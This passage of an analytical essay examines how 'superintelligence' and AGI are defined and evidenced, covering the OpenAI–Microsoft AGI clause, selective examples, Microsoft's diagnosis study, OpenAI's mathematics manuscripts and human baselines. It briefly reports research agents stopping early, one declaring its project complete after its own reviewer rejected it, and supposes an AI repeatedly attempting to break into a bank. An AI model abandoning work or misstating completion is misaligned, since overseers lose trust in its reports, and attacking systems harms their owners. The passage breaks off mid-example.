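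The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, used a much stronger definition in its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. It describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This is close to Good's definition and excludes every system that companies sell today. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable.

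A March draft bill by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) would impose a moratorium on new AI data centers. It quotes this call and names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, among the call's supporters. They supported a ban on machines that significantly outperform everyone at nearly everything. That doesn't mean they would support a ban on machines that match ordinary people across a broad range of tasks. A politician who cited the call in favor of this second ban would be equivocating on the phrase "a ban on superintelligence".

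The statement's conditions also don't specify how many scientists make a broad consensus or how to measure public support. This is acceptable in a petition, whose signatories only need to agree on a direction, but a law would have to specify who decides whether the conditions have been met.

### OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

When money depends on a definition, each side has a reason to want a different one. Microsoft's early investments in OpenAI gave it rights to use all of OpenAI's technology except AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from declaring AGI early, while Microsoft stood to gain from a strict standard.

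In December 2024, the technology publication The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial standard, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI when it had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. This is more precise than the phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter, because an accountant can add up profits. But "could generate" still requires a forecast if the profits haven't been earned yet.

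But profit is a poor measure of intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from a mediocre system if it had a monopoly, or nothing from a brilliant one if it gave the system away. A price war could delay the date when AGI counts as achieved by several years without making any model less capable. The figure may have suited the investors, who wanted to know when they would be repaid, but it would be a mistake to quote it as a scientific definition.

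In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. OpenAI would continue to share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. OpenAI could no longer settle the matter alone, but the announcement did not say what standard the experts would use. Two panels of honest experts could reach opposite verdicts if one followed OpenAI's charter and the other required a system to match people at every cognitive task.

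The companies changed the arrangement again in April 2026, so that OpenAI's payments continue until 2030 regardless of its technological progress, up to a total cap. When the payments stop therefore doesn't depend on how AGI is defined. A date is usually the better choice when a contract can use one instead of a disputed word.

### What companies mean by the word

Companies can use "superintelligence" much more loosely when no payment depends on it. In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone. He described an assistant that would know its users well and help them achieve their goals, but he didn't specify what it would have to outperform. His description could therefore fit an assistant only slightly better than today's or a machine that far surpassed every living scientist.

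The word became more common after Trump's order. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* summarizes a CNBC report on earnings calls about a month later. Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, switched from "AI" to "super intelligence", while the chief executives of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet continued to say "AI". Zuckerberg and Musk may have wanted to please the White House or impress investors, or they may believe the word is accurate. We can't tell which from the change in vocabulary, and it isn't evidence that their systems had overtaken those of the other three companies.

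Tom's Guide recommends asking what a company measured, who evaluated the system, and whether the results hold outside the conditions the company chose. It also distinguishes the goal of building superintelligence from the claim to have built it. A company can truthfully say "we are working toward superintelligence" even if it never gets there, but it ought to provide evidence if it says "we have built superintelligence."

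That distinction may become harder to make in the United States. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that Trump said the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what public companies tell investors, will soon require the term. A binding rule would probably require a formal process that weighs its costs and benefits, and companies could challenge it in court on free speech grounds. Neither the White House nor the commission immediately gave details.

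If such a rule took effect with the order's current definition, a shop that uses software to predict umbrella sales would have to report that it uses super intelligence. Investors would therefore learn very little from seeing the term in a company's accounts.

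## A broad label introduced beside favourable examples

In an Arab News column on superintelligence, the political scientist Majid Rafizadeh quotes Bostrom's definition and then cites OpenAI's report in September 2026 that thousands of AI agents had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. He calls this "a concrete illustration of the kind of leap involved". The proof concerns one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. Rafizadeh doesn't claim that superintelligence has arrived, but a reader could easily conclude from the column that a system that solves a Millennium problem is superintelligent, and that OpenAI therefore has such a system.

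That inference uses the example both to show what "superintelligence" means and as evidence that the word applies to OpenAI's system, but the example can't do both. If the word means "whatever can do things like this", the system qualifies by definition and we learn nothing about its other abilities. If the word keeps Bostrom's meaning, which covers virtually all domains, the proof is evidence about only one of them.

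People go from a few impressive examples to a broad label because this inference usually works for other people. Somebody who proves a famous theorem can almost certainly read a contract and plan a holiday, since human mental abilities tend to go together. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee suggests that because most people find mathematics very hard, AI's success at it may lend credence to the idea that AI is approaching AGI. But mathematics may be unusually easy for AI to learn. According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, answers in mathematics are right or wrong, so models can learn from their mistakes more easily than in messier fields.

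### What ten hand-picked examples show

Suppose that a system beats experts on 60 of 200 tasks, or 30 percent. Its promoter can always show ten wins and its critic ten failures, and all twenty examples will be genuine. If somebody instead drew ten tasks at random, allowing repeats, the chance that all ten were wins would be

$$0.3^{10} \approx 0.0000059,$$

or about six in a million. (If the ten tasks had to be different, it would be about three in a million.)

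A much stronger system might win 180 of the 200 tasks, or 90 percent. The table compares the two.

| What the reader sees | Chance with the 30% system | Chance with the 90% system |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random tasks, all wins | 0.0006% | 35% |
| Ten wins picked by a promoter | 100% | 100% |
| Ten failures picked by a critic | 100% | 100% |

Ten random wins are $(0.9/0.3)^{10} = 3^{10} = 59{,}049$ times as likely with the stronger system. After seeing them, a reader who had no idea which system she was looking at could be almost certain it was the stronger one. Ten hand-picked wins would leave her as unsure as before, because the promoter could have found them with either system.

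Even a slight suspicion of hand-picking greatly weakens the evidence. If the reader thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the promoter picked the wins, the ratio falls from 59,049 to about 35. At 50 percent, it falls to only 1.35.

She could learn much more from the number of attempts, because the weaker system needs about 33 random attempts to get ten wins and the stronger one needs about 11. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems in mathematics and computer science. The announcement, which Human Progress reprints, openly called them "a selection of ten results". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that it spent less than $2,000 on each, and added that there was no news of how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

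A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on an unconfirmed rumor that the team had tried about 500 problems. If it were true, and every attempt cost $2,000, the ten results would have cost $1 million, or $100,000 each. That might still be cheap for a major theorem, but it is fifty times the advertised price.

### Microsoft's "medical superintelligence"

A company can also attach a broad label to a careful test. In June 2025, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, had correctly diagnosed up to 85 percent of a set of difficult cases, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians.

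The full study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), used 304 consecutive cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025, rather than a hand-picked set. Each case began with a few sentences about the patient. The physician or AI then asked questions and ordered tests, and a language model with the full case file revealed only what they asked for. Another model graded the final diagnosis, counting it as correct if any error would leave the patient's treatment largely unchanged.

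MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and another who watches the costs. The results below use OpenAI's o3 model.

| Who made the diagnoses | Cases | Correct | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 304 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, cheaper setting | 304 | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, most accurate setting | 304 | 85.5% | $7,184 |
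| 21 physicians | The latest 56 | 19.9% | $2,963 |

The physicians saw only the latest 56 cases, but this doesn't explain the gap, because one version of MAI-DxO got 83.9 percent of those same cases right.

The choice of physicians and the rules they worked under matter more. The 17 primary care doctors and four hospital generalists could not use search engines, language models or other online medical sources. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* adds that they had no access to colleagues, specialists or textbooks. Microsoft had a good reason to ban searching, because the cases are online and a search could have found the answer. But Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, object that such resources are central to modern medicine, and that 21 generalists are too few to support broad conclusions.

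The complaint that the study had too few physicians is the weaker of the two. The physicians made 764 diagnoses between them, and even the best physician got only 41 percent right, so recruiting more generalists probably wouldn't close the gap. Letting them look things up and consult specialists might narrow it considerably, but we can't tell from the study by how much.

The study also can't show how the system would do in an ordinary clinic. The journal chooses cases because they are difficult and instructive, and none of the patients was healthy or had a benign condition. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore couldn't measure false alarms and don't know whether the gains extend to everyday illness. Suppose 20 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have a rare disease. A system that recognizes 85 percent of these cases would find 17. If it also wrongly diagnosed a rare disease in 10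 percent of the other patients, it would raise 98 false alarms.

The study is good evidence that MAI-DxO beats unaided generalist doctors at diagnosing difficult published cases. But "medical superintelligence" suggests a system that far surpasses doctors at all of medicine, including treatment and the routine patients who make up most of a doctor's day. Microsoft claimed only to be on the path to it, but the label could still affect how patients behave. Tom's Guide warns that the word "superintelligence" may influence how carefully people check a chatbot's answers.

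### From "Sparks" to the *Nature* commentary

Microsoft researchers had earlier put a broad label beside a collection of examples in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023). Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues described experiments with an early version of GPT-4, such as asking it to draw a unicorn using computer code and to prove in rhyme that there are infinitely many prime numbers. They argued that one could reasonably view the model as an early, incomplete version of an AGI. They also reported failures in arithmetic and planning, and admitted that their approach was informal and subjective. The modest word "sparks" makes their claim hard to refute because it doesn't specify how many failed tasks would count against it.

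Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made a bolder claim in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" we already have artificial systems that are generally intelligent. An excerpt in Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* lists some of their evidence. In a Turing test, where judges converse with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which, they took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. Language models have also achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad and generated scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed.

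This list is broader than a list of ten theorems would be, so it is better evidence of generality. But it includes only successes, and we can't tell how often the same systems failed at similar tasks, so it is weaker evidence of reliability.

The commentary does give a standard for judging the examples. According to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, it sets out three tiers of evidence:

- **Turing-test level** requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
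- **Expert level** requires gold-medal olympiad performance, PhD-level problem solving in several domains, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level** requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs of a kind that few people achieve.

Chen and colleagues argue that we also assess people's general intelligence by looking for increasingly demanding evidence. That is true, but with people we already know that someone who succeeds at one hard task is usually competent at many easier ones.

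The superhuman tier could also mislead a reader who took it as a test for superintelligence. A system that made revolutionary breakthroughs in mathematics but did poorly at everything else would be a savant in Sotos's sense. General intelligence does not require superintelligence, according to the commentary, so anyone who cites the commentary to show that superintelligence has arrived is using a claim about general intelligence to support a different one.

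Rodriguez Louro and Rodger argued in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026), published the same week as the commentary, that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. They were not replying to the commentary in particular, but if they are right, outscoring individuals on exams shows little about whether AI matches what people achieve together. An anonymous blogger replied directly in a post also titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), arguing that the commentary redefines intelligence. This charge needs more support, because Chen and colleagues don't require a generally intelligent system to master every task, and nobody requires that of people either.

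### How OpenAI's mathematics problems were selected

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, nearly all of them produced by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that each result took, on average, computing equivalent to roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro. This time the number of attempts is also roughly known, because International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems in an internal evaluation and published the results it judged significant enough.

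Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 percent. They also found that 42 percent came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The success rate therefore depends on what we count:

| What counts as a success | Approximate number | Share of 4,000 |
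|---|---|---|
| OpenAI published a result | 372 | 9% |
| OpenAI claimed a full solution | 234 | 6% |
| The result has a complete Lean proof | 156 | 4% |

These percentages could be too low, because OpenAI may have left out correct results that it considered minor, and more Lean proofs may follow. They could also be too high, because some of the unchecked proofs may be wrong.

Mathematicians had not solved any of these 4,000 problems, and most would solve none of them in an afternoon, so a success rate of 4 percent is better than it sounds. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45 percent. OpenAI may have used a different set of problems, so the lower rate does not necessarily mean that the model got worse.

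It is still unclear how OpenAI chose the problems. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), several mathematicians doubted that anyone at the company would have thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suspected that the model had posed those questions itself. *Scientific American* asked OpenAI about this and got no answer. A model that chooses its own questions may favor those it can answer, in which case its success rate would be weak evidence of how well it answers questions that mathematicians choose.

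Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. This would let mathematicians see whether the failures were harder than the successes or just more numerous.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure, but that the exceptions include work related to the Riemann hypothesis and a proof of a case of the Hodge conjecture. These exceptions are among the most famous results and may be the most impressive, but they don't show what the fixed procedure can do.

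In an earlier experiment, First Proof, the company did not choose the problems. Eleven mathematicians contributed ten unpublished problems from their own research and gave AI developers a week to solve them. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten, according to its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). It claimed six solutions, then withdrew one, leaving at least five that were probably right, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. The Sociable reports that publicly available systems had confidently offered proofs for all ten, but only two were correct.

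Because the failures were reported, readers could see a difference between the internal model and the public ones. But ten problems are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Even if they had been a random sample of such problems, five successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19 to 81 percent.

### What anyone has checked

OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two depended. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI corrected 14 more, and that a company representative said it had published about half of the results without full verification. These 17 manuscripts may not be the only ones with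 errors, because nobody has searched the rest thoroughly. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also expects some errors, perhaps serious ones.

A Lean proof rules out mistakes in the reasoning, but somebody still has to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the original problem. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had done this for the October results. For Navier–Stokes, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the argument in OpenAI's paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

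On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results. One is a claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. OpenAI published the argument, and Inc. Russia reports that three specialists are coordinating the checks, two of whom helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999. Another concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics and is the subject of another Millennium problem. OpenAI has withheld that 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The proof can't serve as an example of what AI can do until other experts can read it.

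OpenAI also told *Scientific American* that nearly every October paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims about how the model worked as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. A theorem can be correct even if OpenAI's account of how the model found it is wrong.

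### Failures that critics select

Critics can choose their examples just as selectively. AI tools once struggled to count the letter "r" in "strawberry", and people often cited this as proof that the tools couldn't think. But Mint reports that in the same period OpenAI's top model scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Counting letters was unusually hard for these models because they process text in chunks rather than letter by letter. The failure, which later models overcame, was a poor guide to how well the tools could do algebra.

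Some reactions to the October manuscripts have the same problem. Lee writes that a colleague found the paper on one of his favorite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin. Infobae quotes Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University calling some of the texts AI garbage, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at cited other authors better. None of these mathematicians claimed to have read a random sample, so their reactions don't show what most of the manuscripts are like.

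A test can also produce low scores because its designers chose hard problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a set of unsolved problems that mathematicians chose because current techniques probably can't solve them. A model could score low on that set without being bad at mathematics. Similarly, the 19.9 percent in Microsoft's study doesn't mean that doctors misdiagnose four out of five patients, because the journal had selected cases that doctors find hard.

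The *Nature* commentary makes the enthusiasts' usual complaint about the AI effect, objecting to hypotheses that "retreat before each new success" (quoted in the online notes *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?*, 2026). But a critic may have a good reason to present a new failure, such as to refute a new claim that a system never makes mistakes.

### When one example is enough

A few examples can be enough to show that something is possible. Epoch AI calls the best mathematical results an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research. If a machine has proved one important new theorem, then machines can prove such theorems, however many earlier attempts failed.

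The example has to be genuine, though. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found the solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, said "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The examples did show that GPT-5 could search the literature well.

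Rare achievements can also matter more than averages. People remember scientists for their best discoveries and hardly care how many of their other ideas failed. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote on X that a person who had achieved OpenAI's result on the Riemann hypothesis would get "an instant Fields Medal". If the result holds up, the model's failures on other problems don't make it less important.

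The same is true of dangerous abilities, which can pose a serious risk even when the average success rate is low. Suppose an AI has a 0.1 percent chance of breaking into a bank on each attempt. If it can make 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63 percent.

Averages matter most when people can't easily tell successes from failures. A mathematician with a reliable way to check proofs can discard 95 bad ones and keep five good ones. A doctor who gets 100 diagnoses can't do the same, because the wrong ones may look just as convincing and patients need treatment before anyone finds out which are wrong. A system with the same success rate in both fields could therefore be valuable in mathematics but dangerous in medicine.

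The table gives the evidence that some common claims would need.

| Claim | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| AI can produce an important new proof | One verified proof |
| A system sometimes makes elementary mistakes | One confirmed mistake |
| A system solves most problems of a certain kind | Its results on a random sample of those problems |
| A system diagnoses patients better than doctors do | A sample of ordinary patients, and doctors with their usual resources |
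| A system far exceeds people in virtually all domains | Results and human comparisons from a broad sample of domains |

Epoch AI says its problem set can provide something of a "denominator" for AI's mathematical achievements, because the list is fixed and readers can see which problems remain unsolved. But the set covers only mathematics, so even a perfect score wouldn't show how an AI system compares with people in other fields.

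If people reliably beat a system at even one intellectual activity, it is not superintelligent in Good's sense. Under Bostrom's definition, a critic has to show that the system fails in a substantial share of domains.

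## Who or what the system is compared with

Whether a system outperforms people depends on which people it is compared with. *Expressivity and Speech Synthesis* (2024) asks whether software that speaks with feeling must outdo the most charismatic speakers to count as "superhuman", or only the "average Joe". Software could pass the easier test years before the harder one, and reporters could call either result superhuman.

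| Comparator | What a win would show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Median adult | The system does the task better than most people | Most adults never learned the skill |
| Trained professional | It can compete with people who do the work for a living | Professionals vary widely |
| Best individual | No single person does it as well | The best person is hard to identify |
| Expert team | It beats people who share the work and correct each other | The team's size and time change the result |
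| All of humanity | It does what nobody has managed | Nobody can run the test |
| Person with ordinary tools | It beats what people can do with books, search engines and software | Somebody has to fix the list of tools |
| Person with current AI | People make the AI's work worse | The standard rises as AI improves |
| Previous best system | AI has improved | No people take part |

The median adult is a weak baseline in any field that takes training, because most adults can't read an X-ray or speak Finnish. For AGI, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes comparing the AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school and who get the same instructions, answer format and tools. This somewhat stronger baseline suits a claim about ordinary reasoning, but a superintelligence in Good's sense would have to beat specialists at their own work.

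The closest we can come to comparing a machine with all of humanity is to give it a problem that people have tried and failed to solve. A machine that proves a famous conjecture has done something humanity had failed to do for decades. But many open problems have had only a few weeks' attention from a handful of specialists, and solving one of those may show only that the machine spent longer on it.

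### Sixty percent or 100 percent

Two human scores on the same test can be far apart, as they are on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Each of its puzzles contains a few pairs of colored grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public. People succeeded in 62 percent of 13,405 attempts, close to the 60 percent the test's organizers usually quote for the average test-taker. But the organizers also give the human score as 100 percent, because at least two people solved each puzzle in the final test. A system that scores 80 percent is therefore above one human baseline and below the other.

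The 100 percent could not have come out lower, because the designers dropped any puzzle that fewer than two people had solved. It doesn't mean that some of the participants were brilliant, either. Suppose that ten people each have a 60 percent chance of solving any given puzzle, independently of one another. The chance that at least two of them solve it is

$$1 - 0.4^{10} - 10 \times 0.6 \times 0.4^{9} \approx 0.998.$$

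A panel of ten average people would therefore score 99.8 percent, although none of them is better than the rest. An AI with the same 60 percent chance of solving each puzzle would also score 99.8 percent if it had ten independent tries at each one and needed only two to succeed.

Individual people can fall between the two figures. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97 and 98 percent on the original version of the test and together solved every puzzle. In *H-ARC* (2024), about ten random people online tried each public puzzle, and 98.8 percent of the puzzles were solved by at least one person. The newest version consists of interactive environments and uses a rule similar to that of ARC-AGI-2. Ten people tried each environment, and the designers considered only the environments that at least two people completed, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

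Even the average human score depends on how results are counted. On the final ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, people succeeded in 75 percent of attempts when Chollet and colleagues grouped the results by puzzle, but in 66 percent when they counted every test grid separately. A system that scored 70 percent would be below average by the first count and above it by the second. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a separate scoring rule for AI entries, which get two guesses at each grid and half credit for solving one of a puzzle's two grids. A fair comparison would have to score people in the same way.

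### Time and money

In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 became the first model to pass the nominal human baseline on the original ARC test. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 76 percent at an estimated cost of $200 a puzzle, and 88 percent at $20,000 a puzzle. People who tried the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles earned $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. They averaged 26 attempts a session, so each attempt cost less than $11. At that rate, $20,000 would have paid for more than 1,800 human attempts at one puzzle, although the two sets of puzzles differ.

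Price matters a great deal if the claim is that machines can replace people, but not if the claim is only that a machine can solve such puzzles. AI prices can also fall quickly, so a cost comparison needs a date.

Whether AI outperforms human experts can depend on the time limit. In RE-Bench, published in 2024, the research organization METR gave human experts and AI agents the same seven open-ended problems in AI research. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

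Today's agents are far more capable, so those results don't show who would win now, but the time limit still matters. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tested how well an agent using the model Kimi K3 could write tasks for another model. When the researchers raised the agent's time limit from 45 minutes to 180, its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541, largely because it could try out its drafts on the other model and adjust their difficulty. The subject it scored highest in also changed. No people took this test, but a comparison with people at 45 minutes would have used a score only about a third as high as the one the agent reached in three hours.

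The two sides in a comparison may have the same limits but not put in the same effort. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two research agents that each finished after spending less than half of their budget for AI use. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. A person might have kept working until the last minute. The same paper notes that on another test, PostTrainBench, the testers told GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. Telling a model to continue shows more of what it can do, but it is also a kind of help, so a report of the result should mention it. The report should also give both the time each side was allowed and the time it used.

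### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most thorough recent comparisons of AI with people. Its four preregistered experiments involved 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or AI persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

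The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how many more points AI moved it.

| Persuaders | Recruitment | Hourly pay | Shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | A representative UK sample from the website Prolific | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
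| 19 professional canvassers | A UK fundraising firm | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semifinalists or better at major international competitions | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Returned for the second experiment | £30 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last row uses only the AI results from the second experiment.)

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policy proposals they expected to argue best, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Apart from the random laypeople, who could win only £10, every group competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters and selected laypeople also earned a bonus for each conversation based on how well they did relative to AI. Low pay or lack of preparation is therefore unlikely to explain AI's lead over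 the experts.

AI also seems to have done better than the best individual. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each human persuader's effect, and the highest estimate was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. But the debaters had only about 18 conversations each in the first experiment, too few to measure one person precisely, so the method pulls each estimate toward the group's average. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance.

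AI's advantage disappeared when it was limited to human speed and message length. Debaters in the first experiment wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The researchers then limited AI to messages of roughly the debaters' length and made it wait about as long before replying. Under those limits, the estimated difference between AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95 percent interval from 1.7 points in the debaters' favor to 1.6 in AI's.

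AI was superhuman for the purposes of a campaign that wants to win votes, because the campaign can use it at full speed. The tie is more informative for someone who wants to know whether AI chooses better arguments than a champion debater. Speed and length helped mainly by letting AI make more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 under the limits. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

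The fourth experiment tested whether AI could persuade people to give away money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave an average of 6.6 pence more, and people who talked to AI gave 21.3 pence more. The claim that AI was more than three times as effective comes from these figures. The exact ratio is uncertain because the interval for the canvassers runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

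When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the first three experiments, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

The study supports a strong claim about text conversations between strangers. But canvassers usually speak to people in person, and the researchers didn't test salespeople, politicians or friends. The human persuaders also couldn't paste in prepared text or get help from AI during a conversation, so they differed from the persuaders a rival campaign would use in 2026.

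### Common faults in human baselines

Few studies are this careful about their human participants. In 2025, Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support reliable comparisons. They wrote a checklist for designing, running and reporting such baselines.

An earlier review, *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023), shows in detail how comparisons with people can go wrong. It examines SuperGLUE and SQuAD, two widely used tests of language understanding on which AI had outscored people. On SuperGLUE, the leading systems beat the human baseline in six of ten tasks.

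The most common fault was that people and machines answered different sets of questions. In BoolQ, one of the SuperGLUE tasks, machines took the whole test, but people answered only 100 questions, or 3 percent of it. People scored 89 percent, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The best of the leading systems scored 3.4 points higher, which is within that margin.

Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and for some tasks nobody had recorded it. The answer keys also contained mistakes. On a question about what affects a moving object's motion, the key marked "mass of the object" as correct and "the object's mass" as wrong, so a careful person would lose a point that a machine might gain by picking up patterns in the data.

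The tests also differed in how they combined people's answers. One task averaged individual scores, but most used a majority vote. If five people each have an 80 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 94 percent of the time. A system that scores 90 percent would beat the average person but lose to the majority vote. In practice, people often make the same mistakes, which would reduce the vote's advantage.

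Declerck and colleagues recommend training human participants properly, paying them more, describing who they were and publishing their individual answers, so that others can recalculate the human score. They found no real evidence that the language models of the time were superhuman, but they also concluded that nobody had shown that people were better.

Some questions may not have a single correct answer. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) collected answers from 117 people on nine tests that cover subjects such as humor and moral reasoning and accept only one answer per question. It recommends comparing AI with the whole range of human answers instead.

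Researchers still borrow human scores from older studies. *CogArena* (2026), a set of psychological experiments for AI agents, takes nearly all its human baselines from published work. It warns that its pictures in one memory or recognition task are probably easier than the photographs in the original study. People would therefore probably do better on its version than the baseline suggests, and an agent could look superhuman because it took an easier test.

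*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Under this standard, AI developers should state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications they had and what resources they could use. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' model reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable gaps.

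### A person using AI

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that comparing AI with unaided people is a mistake. They say that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that people have always gained power through tools. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have its help. On this view, a program that beats an unaided grandmaster at chess is like a crane that lifts more than a weightlifter. The crane's strength doesn't mean that cranes have overtaken humanity, because people operate them.

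AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies with a comparison from a partly joking 2017 paper about whether machines could ever be larger than people. A person standing on top of a train is in some sense larger than the train, but we still say that trains are larger than people. Similarly, AI Futures Project expects some machines to be so much more capable than people that it won't matter whether a person and a machine together are slightly better than the machine alone.

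An invented example shows why the comparison with an aided person can mislead. Suppose that a person and three successive AI systems get these scores on a test:

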